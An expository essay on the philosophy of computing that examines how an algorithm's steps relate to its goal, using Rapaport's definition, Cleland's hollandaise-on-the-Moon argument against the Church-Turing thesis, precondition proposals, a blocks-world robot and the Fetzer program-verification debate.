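# When a procedure and its goal come apart: thought experiments about algorithms, purposes and meaning in computing

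## Procedures, goals and the two ways they come apart

The philosophy of computing asks what programs, computers and computations are, and how they relate to the things people use them for. One of its standing problems concerns the procedure and the goal in any useful set of instructions. The procedure is a finite set of steps, described without saying what they are for. The goal is the result that someone wants from carrying them out. A recipe usually has both, with the dish named at the top and the steps underneath, and nobody has much reason to separate them as long as the steps produce the dish.

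Since the 1970s philosophers have described cases in which the executor (the person or machine that carries out the instructions) does every step correctly without achieving the goal, and cases in which the same steps serve two quite different goals. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, gathered several of these cases and asked whether an algorithm consists only of its steps or also includes what the steps are for. That question depends on a few technical terms, some of which have more than one ordinary meaning.

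### Functions, algorithms and programs

In mathematics, a function is a set of ordered pairs. Each pair joins an input to an output, and no input appears with two different outputs. The doubling function contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and so on. The set doesn't describe how to get from 3 to 6. One person might add 3 to itself and another might look the answer up in a table, but both would be computing the same function.

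"Function" also means purpose. *The Philosophy of Computer Science* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a screwdriver, whose function is to turn screws. The two senses are easy to confuse in computing, because a program can compute a function (the pairs) and have a function (the purpose). It is safest to use "function" only for the pairs and to call the purpose a goal.

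An algorithm is, roughly, a fully specified method for getting from inputs to outputs that is certain to stop. Course notes from the University at Buffalo connect it to functions in this way: a function is computable if there is an algorithm that gives, for every input, the output the function pairs with it. The stock example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, the largest number that divides both exactly. Knuth, in *The Art of Computer Programming*, sets it out in three steps:

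1. Divide the first number by the second and note the remainder.
2. If the remainder is zero, stop. The second number is the answer.
3. Otherwise put the second number in place of the first, put the remainder in place of the second, and return to step 1.

Knuth runs the method on 119 and 544. The first division leaves a remainder of 119, so the first round only swaps the two numbers. The next rounds leave remainders of 68, 51, 17 and finally 0, and the answer is 17. The method has the features Knuth requires of any algorithm. It stops, because the remainders are whole numbers that keep shrinking, so they must reach zero. Each step is precise. The method has inputs (an algorithm may have none) and at least one output. Each operation is basic enough for someone to do exactly with pencil and paper in a finite time.

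The three steps involve only dividing, testing for zero and replacing one number with another, so a clerk who had never heard of common divisors could follow them and still arrive at 17. Showing that the steps yield the greatest common divisor takes a separate proof. Knuth's proof is short. Any number that divides both starting numbers also divides the remainder, and any number that divides the second number and the remainder also divides the first, so each round leaves the common divisors unchanged.

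Knuth uses "program" to mean the expression of such a method in a computer language. Several algorithms can compute one function, and many programs can express one algorithm. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) illustrates this with sorting. Mergesort splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Quicksort picks an item, moves smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, and repeats this on each side. Both put the same lists into the same order, so they compute the same function, but programmers regard them as different algorithms. Two programmers who write mergesort will also rarely write the same program.

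### Turing machines and implementation

Alan Turing gave the informal idea of an algorithm a mathematical form in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a tape divided into cells, each of which is blank or holds a symbol. The machine reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of instructions determines what it prints, which way it moves and when it halts. A small table might have two lines: if the cell holds a stroke, move one cell to the right; if the cell is blank, print a stroke and halt. If this machine starts at the left end of a row of three strokes, it leaves a row of four.

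The machine's table contains only strokes, blanks and moves, and nothing about numbers. Describing the machine as adding one depends on an interpretation, an assignment of things to the symbols, in which a row of strokes stands for the number of strokes in it. Rapaport points out that a Turing machine takes nothing in from a user and reports nothing to one. The data are already on the tape when it starts, and the result is on the tape when it halts, where anyone who can interpret the symbols may read it.

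A Turing machine is abstract, so it never wears out or runs out of tape. Implementation is the relation between an abstract computation and the physical system that carries it out. Programmers also use the word more loosely, as when they say that a program implements an algorithm. Accounts of the relation differ. The simplest one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy matches the states of the device with the states of the abstract machine, so that every change in the device corresponds to a change in the machine. The usual objection is that such matches are too easy to find. Rapaport takes implementation to be a kind of interpretation, in which a concrete system gives a meaning to an abstract structure. The philosopher Raymond Turner objects that this gives authority to the wrong side, since the abstract description is the standard by which people judge the device correct or faulty.

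### A definition with the goal in brackets

Rapaport condensed several older accounts of algorithms, Knuth's among them, into one definition. He put the references to an executor in round brackets and the references to a goal in square ones. In paraphrase:

An algorithm (for an executor E) [to accomplish a goal G] is

1. a procedure P, which is a finite set of instructions, each of which
   - consists of finitely many symbols from a finite alphabet, and
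   - is unambiguous (for E: E "knows how" to follow it, E can follow it, following it takes a finite time, and E then "knows" what to do next);
2. where P halts after a finite time
3. [and, when it does, G has come about].

Rapaport puts "knows" in quotation marks because E may be a processor chip. E "knows how" to follow an instruction if it is able to in principle, and "can" follow it if it is able to in practice. A clerk with a broken pencil, for example, knows how to do long division but can't do it at the moment. "Knowing" what comes next doesn't require thought either, only a fixed way of moving from one instruction to the next.

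The executor matters because an instruction that is clear to one executor may be useless to another. Knuth remarks that "toss lightly until mixture is crumbly" is good enough for a trained chef, but an algorithm has to be explicit enough for a computer. Rapaport thinks one could rewrite the definition without the executor, E, though awkwardly.

The text in square brackets is the contested part. Including it gives an algorithm the form "to accomplish G, do P" rather than just "do P". The goal appears twice in the definition. The opening line gives it as the procedure's purpose, and clause 3 requires the procedure to accomplish it. Clause 3 is the stronger demand, since instructions can be for something and fail to bring it about.

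Clause 3 also changes what someone has to examine to tell whether something is an algorithm. Clauses 1 and 2 concern the instructions, the executor and, where the length of a run depends on them, the inputs. Clause 3 adds whatever the goal is about. For Euclid's method, that is a fact of arithmetic, which Knuth's proof settles once and for all. For a goal in the physical world, it may be a changing condition such as the weather. Read strictly, the clause allows the same instructions to be an algorithm for G in one place but not in another. A shorter definition in the Buffalo course notes also requires an algorithm for a problem to output a correct solution to it.

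Rapaport illustrates the two forms with an example from the science writer Brian Hayes. Ants collect their dead in one spot. One could write their instructions as "to create an ant graveyard, gather all your dead in one place", or as two rules: if you see a dead ant and are not carrying one, pick it up; if you see a dead ant and are carrying one, put yours down near it. An ant would need to plan and have some idea of what a graveyard is to follow the first version, but not to follow the two rules.

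This comparison changes two things at once, however, because the first version also words the instruction itself in terms of the goal. Rapaport notes that a cleaner contrast leaves the two rules as they are and writes "to create an ant graveyard" in front of them. Then every step is the same with the goal or without it, and an ant that follows the rules does exactly what it did before. (The rules never tell the ant to stop, so under clause 2 they make a procedure and not yet an algorithm. The point about the goal survives.)

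### When the steps succeed and the goal fails

Suppose a hotel porter has written instructions to wake the guest in room 12 by going upstairs at six and knocking three times on the door. The porter does this, but the guest is wearing earplugs and sleeps until nine. The porter has carried out the procedure, P, exactly as written without achieving its goal, G, of waking the guest.

This differs from an ordinary bug, in which the written procedure is wrong for its goal. If the sheet listed room 21 instead of room 12, a porter who followed it would fail to wake the guest in room 12 on any normal morning, and the fix would be to correct the sheet. It also differs from a breakdown, in which the executor does not carry out the procedure. If the porter falls asleep at the desk, the sheet is correct but the porter never knocks.

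According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing drew a related distinction in 1950 between errors of functioning, in which a faulty machine fails to execute its instructions, and errors of conclusion, in which the abstract machine is correct but still does not do what it was supposed to do. A breakdown is an error of functioning. The sleeping guest is closer to an error of conclusion, but the hotel case need not involve a faulty document, as the encyclopedia's example does. In that example, a program satisfies its specification (the statement of what the program is supposed to do), but the specification misdescribes what the users wanted.

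A strict manager could say that the sheet was buggy all along because it made no provision for earplugs. But the guest might also have changed rooms or checked out at midnight, and no finite sheet covers everything. A programmer would more likely add a precondition, a statement of what must hold before the procedure starts (here, that the guest is in room 12 and can hear a knock). The sheet is then correct, and the earplugs are part of the circumstances, not a flaw in the sheet. So there is a real boundary between a bug and this kind of failure, but its position depends on what the writer of the instructions was entitled to assume.

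### When the same steps serve two goals

Suppose the owners of two identical houses follow the same rule: switch the hall light on at nine every evening and off at eleven. One does it so that a lodger who comes home late can find the stairs, and the other does it so that burglars will think someone is in. They follow the same steps for different goals. Rapaport also requires that neither goal include the other, which rules out trivial cases. "To light the hall" and "to light the hall for the lodger" would not count as two goals in his sense. Helping a lodger and deterring a burglar do count, because either could succeed while the other failed.

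Nothing has gone wrong in either house, but it is unclear how many algorithms there are.

In the hall, the two goals depend on two physical effects of one lamp. When a procedure works on symbols, the goal may change without any difference in physical effects. The small Turing machine that adds a stroke to a row could keep count of sheep for a farmer or of days for a prisoner. Its table and tape would be identical in both cases, and only the interpretation of the strokes would differ.

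### Two ways of counting

Rapaport describes a narrow and a wide way to count algorithms. On the narrow view, an algorithm has the form "do P", and its operations on symbols determine which algorithm it is. On the wide view, it has the form "to accomplish G, do P", so the goal, or the relation between the procedure and the world, helps determine which algorithm it is. On the narrow view, the two households follow the same algorithm, and the hotel's algorithm worked that morning even though the guest slept on. On the wide view, the households follow different algorithms, and the hotel's failed. People on either side can agree about what happened in both cases but disagree about whether a purpose is part of an algorithm. Hill (2016), in *What an Algorithm Is*, holds that it is.

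Narrow counting also has problems unrelated to goals. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) rejects two obvious standards of sameness. Counting programs as the same algorithm whenever they compute the same function is too coarse, since it would merge mergesort with quicksort, and requiring identical text is too fine, since adding a comment or a blank space would create a new algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue against the natural compromise of grouping programs that are "essentially the same" and calling each group an algorithm, because no single way of grouping them fits the intuitive notion. The 2025 paper replaces the yes-or-no question with a measure of how far apart two programs are, based on chains of changes that preserve what they compute.

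These difficulties matter less for the two households than one might expect, because their instructions are identical word for word. By any standard of sameness that compares only procedures, there is one algorithm. Anyone who still counts two must be distinguishing them by their goals.

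## A sauce recipe followed on the Moon

Hollandaise is a warm sauce made from egg yolks, butter and a little lemon juice. The cook whisks the yolks and juice over gentle heat until they thicken, then beats in melted butter a little at a time. Fat and water normally separate, but a substance in the yolk coats the droplets of fat and stops them from running together. The butter therefore stays spread through the liquid, forming a mixture called an emulsion.

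The philosopher Carol Cleland used hollandaise as an example in a 1993 article, *Is the Church-Turing Thesis True?*, and came back to it in 2002. Rapaport retells the example with a trip to the Moon. On Earth, a cook mixes eggs and oil and gets hollandaise. On the Moon, the cook carries out the same procedure but misses the goal, because no emulsion forms and the result is a mess of eggs and oil.

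Rapaport only asks his readers to suppose that the recipe fails on the Moon, and the chemistry is doubtful. (With oil in place of butter, the sauce is also closer to mayonnaise.) Weaker gravity would not stop an emulsion from forming, so a cook in a pressurised lunar kitchen would probably get a good sauce. On the surface, with almost no air pressure, the water in the eggs would boil away. Cleland's argument doesn't depend on any of this. Peterson and Lepage (2012), in *Cleland on Church's Thesis and the Limits of Computation*, quote her 1993 remark about hollandaise, which compares the recipe with a Turing machine and doesn't mention the Moon. In another passage they quote, she compares possible worlds whose causal structure differs from ours. The Moon is a milder case because it has the same laws of nature as Earth and only the conditions differ.

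### Mundane procedures

Cleland calls everyday instructions such as recipes and directions "mundane procedures". In *The Church-Turing Thesis and Effective Mundane Procedures*, Horsten and Roelants (1995) summarise her view that a mundane procedure is a list of instructions to perform certain kinds of action in a given order. A Turing machine's table fits that description too, but someone who follows a recipe sets off causal processes, such as heat passing into the yolks and the whisk breaking the fat into droplets. A Turing machine is an abstract object, so its "printing" and "moving" have no physical effects.

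Cleland calls a mundane procedure effective if following it always leads to a certain kind of outcome. Whether a procedure is effective depends on the goal, since a good recipe for hollandaise is useless for making a cake. It also depends on the world, because the outcome depends on the causal processes that the cook's actions set off. Peterson and Lepage illustrate this with instructions for lighting a fire, which would not be effective under water. Rapaport makes the same point by imagining the hollandaise recipe being followed on the Moon.

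Cleland's test of an effective procedure corresponds to clause 3 of Rapaport's definition of an algorithm, which requires that the goal has been achieved when the procedure halts. She uses this test to challenge a central claim in the theory of computation.

### The Church-Turing thesis

"Effective" already had a technical meaning in logic, mathematics and computer science, distinct from its everyday one, according to *The Church-Turing Thesis* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Roughly, a method is effective if a clerk could carry it out with pencil and paper by following a finite list of exact instructions, without insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example.

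That description is informal, and in the 1930s several mathematicians proposed exact replacements. Turing offered his machines, Alonzo Church offered a system of symbolic rules called the lambda calculus, and Kurt Gödel defined a class of functions called the general recursive functions. The three definitions look different but pick out the same functions. The Church-Turing thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is that this class contains every function whose values an effective method can produce. If the thesis is true, then whenever a clerk could work out a function by rote, some Turing machine can compute it.

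The thesis links an informal idea to an exact one, so nobody can prove it as one proves a theorem. Peterson and Lepage point out that a single function could still refute it, if some effective method computes that function and no Turing machine does. They count the agreement among the 1930s definitions as evidence for the thesis.

Cleland distinguishes three claims that people have made under the name of the thesis:

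- The whole-number claim: every effectively computable function from whole numbers to whole numbers is Turing-computable.
- The all-functions claim: every effectively computable function of any kind is Turing-computable.
- The procedures claim: every effective procedure is Turing-computable.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it. Cleland regards the whole-number claim as the original thesis and thinks it is open to question. She thinks the all-functions claim is false in at least some possible worlds, and the procedures claim is simply false. The sauce recipe is part of her argument against the procedures claim.

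### Whether the sauce touches the thesis

Cleland concludes that "there are no Turing machines which are effective for making Hollandaise sauce." That is true, but the Moon is irrelevant, because an abstract machine can't make hollandaise on Earth either, just as it can't put ink on a real sheet of paper.

*Are Class Lectures Computable?* (Rapaport, 2010) includes an exchange from Rapaport's 2010 class at Buffalo. A student observed that a Turing machine considered as a concept has no effects, whereas a built one would have effects like any other physical object. Rapaport agreed, and suggested that Cleland was comparing pictures of apples with real oranges. A fair comparison would set a built machine beside a cook, or an abstract machine beside an abstract recipe. Another student proposed sending a built machine's 0s and 1s to a device that treats them as commands to do something physical.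 Peterson and Lepage similarly describe a machine that makes hollandaise as a Turing machine plugged into a food processor, and they invite anyone who disagrees to produce a counterexample.

Suppose someone built this kitchen. Sensors would report the mixture's temperature and thickness as numerals, and a controller would turn those readings into numerals that set the stove and the whisk. An ordinary Turing machine could compute the controller's function from readings to commands. If the kitchen moved to Rapaport's Moon, the controller would still issue the same commands for the same readings, and only the eggs and oil would behave differently. So the failure on the Moon doesn't reveal a function that Turing machines can't compute.

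Peterson and Lepage add that, to the best of their knowledge, no decent mathematician or philosopher of the 1930s held that Turing machines could reproduce every physical phenomenon. In defence, Cleland says that computer scientists have since often treated the thesis as a limit on all computation. The sauce example is a reasonable answer to anyone who takes the thesis as a limit on everything that instructions can bring about. It doesn't bear on the claim about whole-number functions, because sauce is not the value of a function.

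### An object that computes by moving

A physical process can challenge a claim about functions only if it produces the values of a function, so Cleland offered a second example. In it, an object moves at unit speed through a world where space and time are perfectly continuous. Its motion pairs each moment with a place. If the times and places stand for real numbers (all the numbers on a continuous line, including those with endless decimals), the object computes the function that pairs every real number with itself. A Turing machine can't do that, because most real numbers have no finite description and the machine would never finish reading its input.

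Horsten and Roelants argue that it is unclear which instruction the object is following. If "travel at speed one" counts, then "stay put" presumably counts too, and every stone is computing something. They also argue that it is unclear which function the object computes. Nothing in nature fixes where to start measuring distance, and moving the starting point by five units turns "x is paired with x" into "x is paired with x + 5". If we could assign numbers to times and places however we liked, we could make the object compute any function, and computability would become trivial.

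Horsten and Roelants's main objection turns Cleland's argument against her. She argues that Turing machines are mathematical objects, and that sharing a structure with a physical process does not make them physical. By the same reasoning, times and places are physical, and sharing a structure with the real numbers does not make them numbers. So if her argument holds, mundane procedures compute no numerical functions, and the whole-number claim is trivially true because no mundane procedure could be a counterexample. Horsten and Roelants conclude that Cleland has analysed a physical notion of effectiveness, whereas Turing's is an informal mathematical one.

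Rapaport (2007) records in *What Is a Procedure?* that Cleland's rejoinder appeared in the same issue of *Minds and Machines*. She replied that mundane procedures and Turing-machine procedures are different kinds, and that a single series of physical actions can carry out both. She also argued that if people can let strokes on a tape or the states of a personal computer stand for whole numbers, she can let times and places stand for real numbers.

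This answers the objection that mundane procedures can never operate on numbers, but not the worry that the assignment of numbers to physical things may be arbitrary. When a row of strokes stands for the number of strokes in it, anyone can check the assignment by counting. Cleland needs a comparable restriction on how times and places stand for numbers. Horsten and Roelants add that the restriction must not rely on the mathematical idea of effectiveness, or her account would depend on the notion it is meant to replace.

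Peterson and Lepage also object that pairing numbers is not the same as computing them. A person may know that the square of 7 is 49 without being able to work it out, and a graph displays a function without computing it. This is a fair objection to the moving object, which never starts with one number and finds another. Two of their other arguments are weaker. They say that an object couldn't pass through every point of a continuous path, because no point has a next point. But an object can have a position at every moment without having a next position, and the ordinary mathematics of motion describes this. They also argue that every procedure needs a finite description, so mundane procedures are no more numerous than Turing machines. But this doesn't show that the two kinds compute the same functions, just as pairing off the whole numbers with the even numbers doesn't show that every whole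 number is even.

Better physical challenges to the thesis would use separate, readable results instead of continuous motion. Horsten and Roelants describe a device that measures the spin of electrons as they arrive and records one of two values for each. If it ran forever, it would pair every whole number with one of the two values, and it seems very unlikely that a Turing machine could compute the sequence. They concede that the details are tricky and that no such example is fully convincing. *What is Church's Thesis?* (2002) considers physical systems that settle into one of a set of distinct states. It argues that settling is so easy, repeatable and mindless that it might count as a basic operation, alongside making marks on paper. The paper suggests, without proving it, that adding this operation would allow the computation of functions that Turing machines can't compute. Both examples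 bear on the thesis in a way the sauce does not, because someone could read their results as values.

### Effective steps and successful ones

Peterson and Lepage also try to remove the disagreement by distinguishing two words. They call a procedure "effective" if its instructions are finite and unambiguous, and "efficient" if it gives the desired result, rather than in the usual sense of saving time or effort. A Turing machine that adds one to a number is effective, and it is efficient for adding one. If someone wants five times the cube of a number, the same machine is still effective but no longer efficient. Likewise, the sauce recipe is effective on both Earth and the Moon but efficient only on Earth.

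This describes the case clearly, but it doesn't show that Cleland was wrong to connect procedures with results. The standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia also concerns a method "for achieving some desired result". Arithmetic and cooking differ in the kind of result they produce. Long division done without mistakes gives the same quotient on the Moon as in Paris, so a logician has little reason to ask where the clerk is sitting. A cook does have to consider the location, because the same cooking steps can lead to different results in different places.

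### Recipes and improvisation

One might also deny that recipes are algorithms. In *A Philosophy of Material Culture* (2013), the philosopher Beth Preston criticises what she calls the centralized control model, in which a maker forms a complete plan and then carries it out. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, this model leaves no room for genuine improvisation because it treats every action as the execution of a plan. Rapaport cites Preston for the view that recipes are improvisational, and says that calling a recipe an algorithm should be more controversial than it is.

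Rapaport's own comparison is with a teacher's lesson plan. The teacher might plan to hold up a small object but choose it only when class begins, picking up a piece of chalk, or a pencil if there is no chalk. The teacher might also change the order of topics in response to students' questions, and cut material when time runs short. Rapaport concludes that such plans are probably procedures but not algorithms. They resemble specifications, which a programmer must fill in with details to get a program. He thinks the result would be Turing-computable once those details were added.

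This describes most cookbooks well. "Season to taste" depends on a judgment that the recipe doesn't supply. The point also weakens Cleland's use of recipes as model cases of effective procedures, because the technical notion excludes insight and ingenuity. But it doesn't answer the Moon example. A food manufacturer could give every quantity in grams, every temperature in degrees and the whisk's speed in turns per minute, leaving nothing to the cook's judgment, and the recipe would still end in a mess on Rapaport's Moon. If anything, the loose recipe has the advantage, since a good cook who saw the mixture separating would try something else.

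### Keeping the recipe on Earth

Perhaps the fault lies with whoever used the recipe on the Moon. Rapaport compares the recipe to a partial function, which has values for some inputs but not others. If only whole numbers from zero upwards are available, 5 minus 3 is 2 but 3 minus 5 has no value, and nobody regards this as a defect in subtraction. Similarly, a program for adding two whole numbers need not specify what happens when a user types in a word. Rapaport suggests that one could limit the recipe to Earth and guarantee nothing about the Moon.

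The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the recipe's inputs are eggs and oil, which may be the same on the Moon as on Earth. The surroundings have changed, but the recipe doesn't list them as an input. To treat the Moon as outside the recipe's domain, someone has to add the cook's location to the inputs or state it as a precondition, as a careful hotelier might have done for the guest with earplugs.

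The computer scientist Stuart Shapiro, a colleague of Rapaport's at Buffalo, proposes doing this for every algorithm. He accepts the form "to accomplish G, do P" but requires G to include everything relevant. The sauce recipe then begins "to make hollandaise sauce on Earth, do P". Shapiro would put the added conditions in the program's precondition and postcondition, so that the full statement has three parts:

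- Precondition: the cook is on Earth and has eggs and oil.
- Procedure: P.
- Postcondition: the bowl holds hollandaise.

The recipe is correct if, whenever the precondition holds and the cook carries out P, the postcondition holds at the end. On the Moon the precondition is false, so a spoiled sauce there doesn't show that the recipe is incorrect. To support the proposal, Rapaport cites the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who notes that it is hard to keep a blueprint with its building, whereas a programmer can write a specification into the code itself. Some programming systems can also check such conditions during a run.

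Shapiro's proposal deals well with the lunar case as Rapaport tells it, but "everything relevant" is hard to specify. "On Earth" is a poor substitute for a set of physical conditions, because it includes the summit of Everest, where the cook might struggle, and excludes a heated and pressurised kitchen on the Moon, where the sauce might succeed. Listing pressures and temperatures would be better, but the list may always omit something, as any model of the world may. The writer of the recipe cannot solve this by requiring "conditions in which P makes hollandaise". Every recipe would then be correct, even one for making hollandaise from sand, because a failure would only show that the conditions had not been met. A useful precondition has to be something the cook can check before seeing the result.

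The proposal also does not settle the dispute over how to count algorithms. Shapiro takes the wide view, which includes the goal and its conditions in the algorithm. Someone who holds the narrow view can accept the same three-part statement but say that only the middle part is the algorithm and the other two are the specification people use to judge it.

### The Denver cake mix

Rapaport's other suggestion does change the instructions. He has been told that cake mixes sold in Denver, about a mile above sea level, come with alternative directions. Air pressure is lower at that height, so water boils at a lower temperature and the gas bubbles in the batter expand more. A cake made by the ordinary directions can rise too fast and collapse. The maker prints both sets of directions, and the baker chooses between them.

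A hollandaise recipe could have the same form: if the location is Earth, do P; if it is the Moon, do Q. Rapaport notes that Q might only output an error message. The cook on the Moon would still have no sauce, but would know not to waste eggs trying to make it.

Shapiro's proposal adds "on Earth" to the goal and leaves P unchanged, whereas the Denver form adds a test and a second branch to the procedure. This matters for the narrow view because even someone who identifies algorithms purely by their steps would count the Denver form as a different procedure. The Denver form also requires the executor to find out where the kitchen is.

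The student in Rapaport's class who had distinguished concepts from built machines similarly suggested that a recipe could open with calibration instructions, such as "if the temperature in our universe is such and such, set the following values", with later steps depending on those values. The student saw that this would require sensors, and added that following any instructions already requires judgment about one's surroundings. Rapaport replied that such a recipe amounts to what Preston calls improvising, except that the writer prepares the alternatives beforehand. As he understands it, improvising comedians do much the same, choosing among prepared sketches to suit an audience's suggestions.

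A cook at the stove can respond to cases that the writer of a conditional recipe didn't foresee. The writer can at least add a final branch, "anywhere else, report an error", so that the cook has an instruction for unlisted places. The calibration idea works better for the Moon than for Cleland's worlds with a different causal structure. A thermometer depends on how its materials behave. In a world where eggs and oil obey different laws, mercury might too, and the cook would have no reason to trust the reading.

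### Five minutes, or until thick

So far the lunar cook has always finished the recipe, but that depends on the wording of the main step. If the step is "whisk for five minutes", the cook on Rapaport's Moon does so, stops, and still has a bowl of eggs and oil. The cook has carried out every instruction and the procedure has halted, so, as with the hotel porter, it has worked on the narrow view but failed on the wide one.

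Now suppose the step is "whisk until thick". The cook whisks, checks the mixture, and whisks again if it is still thin. If it never thickens, a cook who follows the instruction and never tires will never stop. The problem is now in the procedure itself, because clause 2 of Rapaport's definition requires an algorithm to halt, and this one doesn't. (If "whisk until thick" counts as a single instruction and not a loop, it breaks clause 1 instead, since each instruction must take a finite time.) Even someone who looks only at the steps has to agree that something has gone wrong. The two wordings may be interchangeable in a kitchen on Earth, where the mixture thickens in about five minutes.

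The instruction "until thick" makes part of the goal a test for stopping. A cook who stops correctly has a thick mixture, which "five minutes" doesn't guarantee. But whether the cook ever stops now depends partly on the eggs and the surroundings, whereas a Turing machine's table and starting tape determine whether it halts, wherever anyone builds it. So even on the narrow view, we can't always tell whether a recipe is an algorithm without knowing something about the world.

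The guarantee also covers only thickness. In lunar shade the mixture might freeze solid, and the cook would then stop with a block of frozen egg and oil, despite having followed the instructions perfectly. To exclude this, the writer would need a better test, and a test that exactly identified hollandaise would put the whole goal into the stopping rule.

A cautious writer can combine the two wordings by telling the cook to whisk until the mixture is thick or ten minutes have passed, whichever comes first, and to report failure if it is still thin. This recipe halts wherever the clock works. Like the Denver directions, it can end in an error message, but the cook checks the mixture instead of the address, so the writer doesn't need to anticipate the Moon.

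## Correct programs whose effects fail

Real computers have failed to achieve their intended goals in much the same way as the hollandaise recipe in the thought experiment. In the 1980s, such failures became part of a heated argument about whether anyone can prove that a program will do what it is meant to do.

### The robot and the misplaced block

A "blocks world" is a small set of toy blocks that artificial intelligence researchers used as a simple setting for programs that plan and act. Rapaport once watched a demonstration in which such a program controlled a robot that picked up and stacked blocks. One block was out of place. The robot picked it up and dropped it, and the program went on executing "perfectly", although the result was not what anyone intended.

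The simplest program that would behave like this keeps a list of positions. Suppose the list gives positions on a table for blocks A and B, and the task is to put A on B. The program sends the robot's hand to A's listed position, closes it, moves it above B, opens it, and changes the list to read "A is on B". Every step depends only on the list, not on where the blocks actually are. If A is two centimetres to the left of its listed position, the fingers catch it by a corner and it falls on the way, but the list still changes to "A is on B". If the next task is to put block C on A, the robot will let go of C in mid-air, and the list will show all three blocks stacked.

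So the program represented the positions of the blocks but couldn't detect them. A programmer could defend it by adding a precondition, as Shapiro proposes for the sauce, that every block is within two millimetres of its listed position. Someone can check this with a ruler before the run, and if it is false, whoever laid out the table is at fault. But each later move also depends on the previous one succeeding. To prove that the run ends with a tower, the programmer has to assume that the hand never lets a block slip, and measuring the table beforehand can't establish that.

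A sensor would reduce what the programmer has to assume. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, describes an industrial robot that forms an internal representation of a wheel assembly on a conveyor belt, reaches for it, and uses video or force sensors to check how well the representation matched the real assembly. The blocks robot could have had a pressure sensor in its fingers. If the pressure fell to zero before the hand reached B, the program would leave the list unchanged and jump to an error routine. That routine might look for A with a camera, correct the list and try again, then call for help after three failures.

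The program needs both the sensor and the routine, because a reading has no effect until some instruction depends on it. The routine covers only the mishaps its writer thought of. If the fingers close on the wrong block and it is the same size as A, the pressure is normal and the list is wrong again. Smith adds that learning from feedback requires "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes", and dropping a toy block is a mistake of that kind.

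### Proving that a bell will ring

Feedback reveals a failure after it has happened. Program verification is the branch of computer science that tries to rule out errors before a program runs, by proving that it meets its specification.

Suppose a program sets a counter to 10, subtracts 1 until the counter reaches 0, and then executes an instruction to ring a bell. One can prove that the program reaches the bell instruction, because the counter falls by 1 each round and reaches 0 after ten. The proof doesn't show that the bell will sound, since a mouse may have chewed through the wire.

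The philosopher James Fetzer argued that gaps of this kind are unavoidable. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, an article in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in machines. With the explanations he gave in the exchange that followed, the argument runs:

1. Mathematical proof can give certainty about abstract things.
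2. An algorithm is abstract, so one can prove what it does.
3. A program running on a computer is part of a physical system of causes and effects.
4. People can know how a physical system will behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.
5. So no proof can guarantee how a program will perform when a machine runs it.

Fetzer concludes that verification, as a completely reliable way of guaranteeing performance, is "not even a theoretical possibility".

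The gap lies between the description and the equipment, however much of the equipment the description includes, so it is not confined to the wire at the edge of the computer. Step 4 applies to the processor too, because a damaged chip might never get as far as the bell instruction, despite the proof that the program reaches it. Someone could also add a bell to the abstract machine, as a variable that changes from "silent" to "ringing", and prove that it rings, but the physical bell could still fail.

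Wiggershaus makes the same distinction in *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*. Translating a program from a language such as C into machine code relates one string of symbols to another. Running the machine code involves a different kind of relation, between symbols and physical states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematical proof can verify the levels above the physical one, but verifying the physical level itself requires testing.

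### What a proof is about

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had attacked verification in 1979, before Fetzer's article. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof because other mathematicians check it, but that nobody wants to read proofs about programs because they are too long and boring. Fetzer thought this was the wrong objection, since even a flawless proof could not guarantee what the physical machine would do.

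One of his targets was the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who wrote in 1969 that programming is an exact science because all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The logician Jon Barwise quoted this sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), his account of the dispute. The mathematician Richard Dudley then wrote to him that Hoare's sentence also contained the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" was ambiguous too, since computer scientists use it both for a program's physical surroundings and for an abstract object in their theories.

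The University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* reproduces another, clearer remark by Hoare. He says that proofs of the program, the compiler (which translates the program for the machine) and the hardware would allow predictions "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". This allows for hardware faults such as a broken wire, so in this passage at least Hoare did not claim what Fetzer denied.

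In a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists (1989) similarly accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, because he had cited no published claim that verification gives an absolute guarantee about programs on real hardware. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer answered that he had cited Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra for the idea, if not for the exact phrase. He also distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but isn't conclusive. He denied having called verification useless, and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. This form of the thesis is hard to reject, and the remaining dispute is mostly about whether anyone had held that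 belief.

William Bevier, Michael Smith (not the Smith of the conveyor belt) and William Young tried to narrow the gap. In a letter that Barwise summarises, they argue that a detailed enough analysis extends the proof down to the computer's logic gates, which behave almost exactly like their mathematical counterparts. They regard verification as a physical science that aims at accurate prediction. Their argument works well for the processor, but it doesn't cover the wire to the bell.

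Barwise argues that a correctness proof is only a theorem about a mathematical model of the program and the computer. It applies to the real computer only as far as the model fits, and people can have good evidence of the fit but usually can't prove it. He calls the failure to distinguish a model from the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification". The same limit applies to all applied mathematics. Dudley's letter gives the example of a satellite, whose orbit one might predict very accurately without claiming to prove where it will be. Barwise thinks computers are a relatively easy case, because people build them and understand how they work. He therefore accepts that verification gives no certainty about machines but rejects Fetzer's pessimism about its value.

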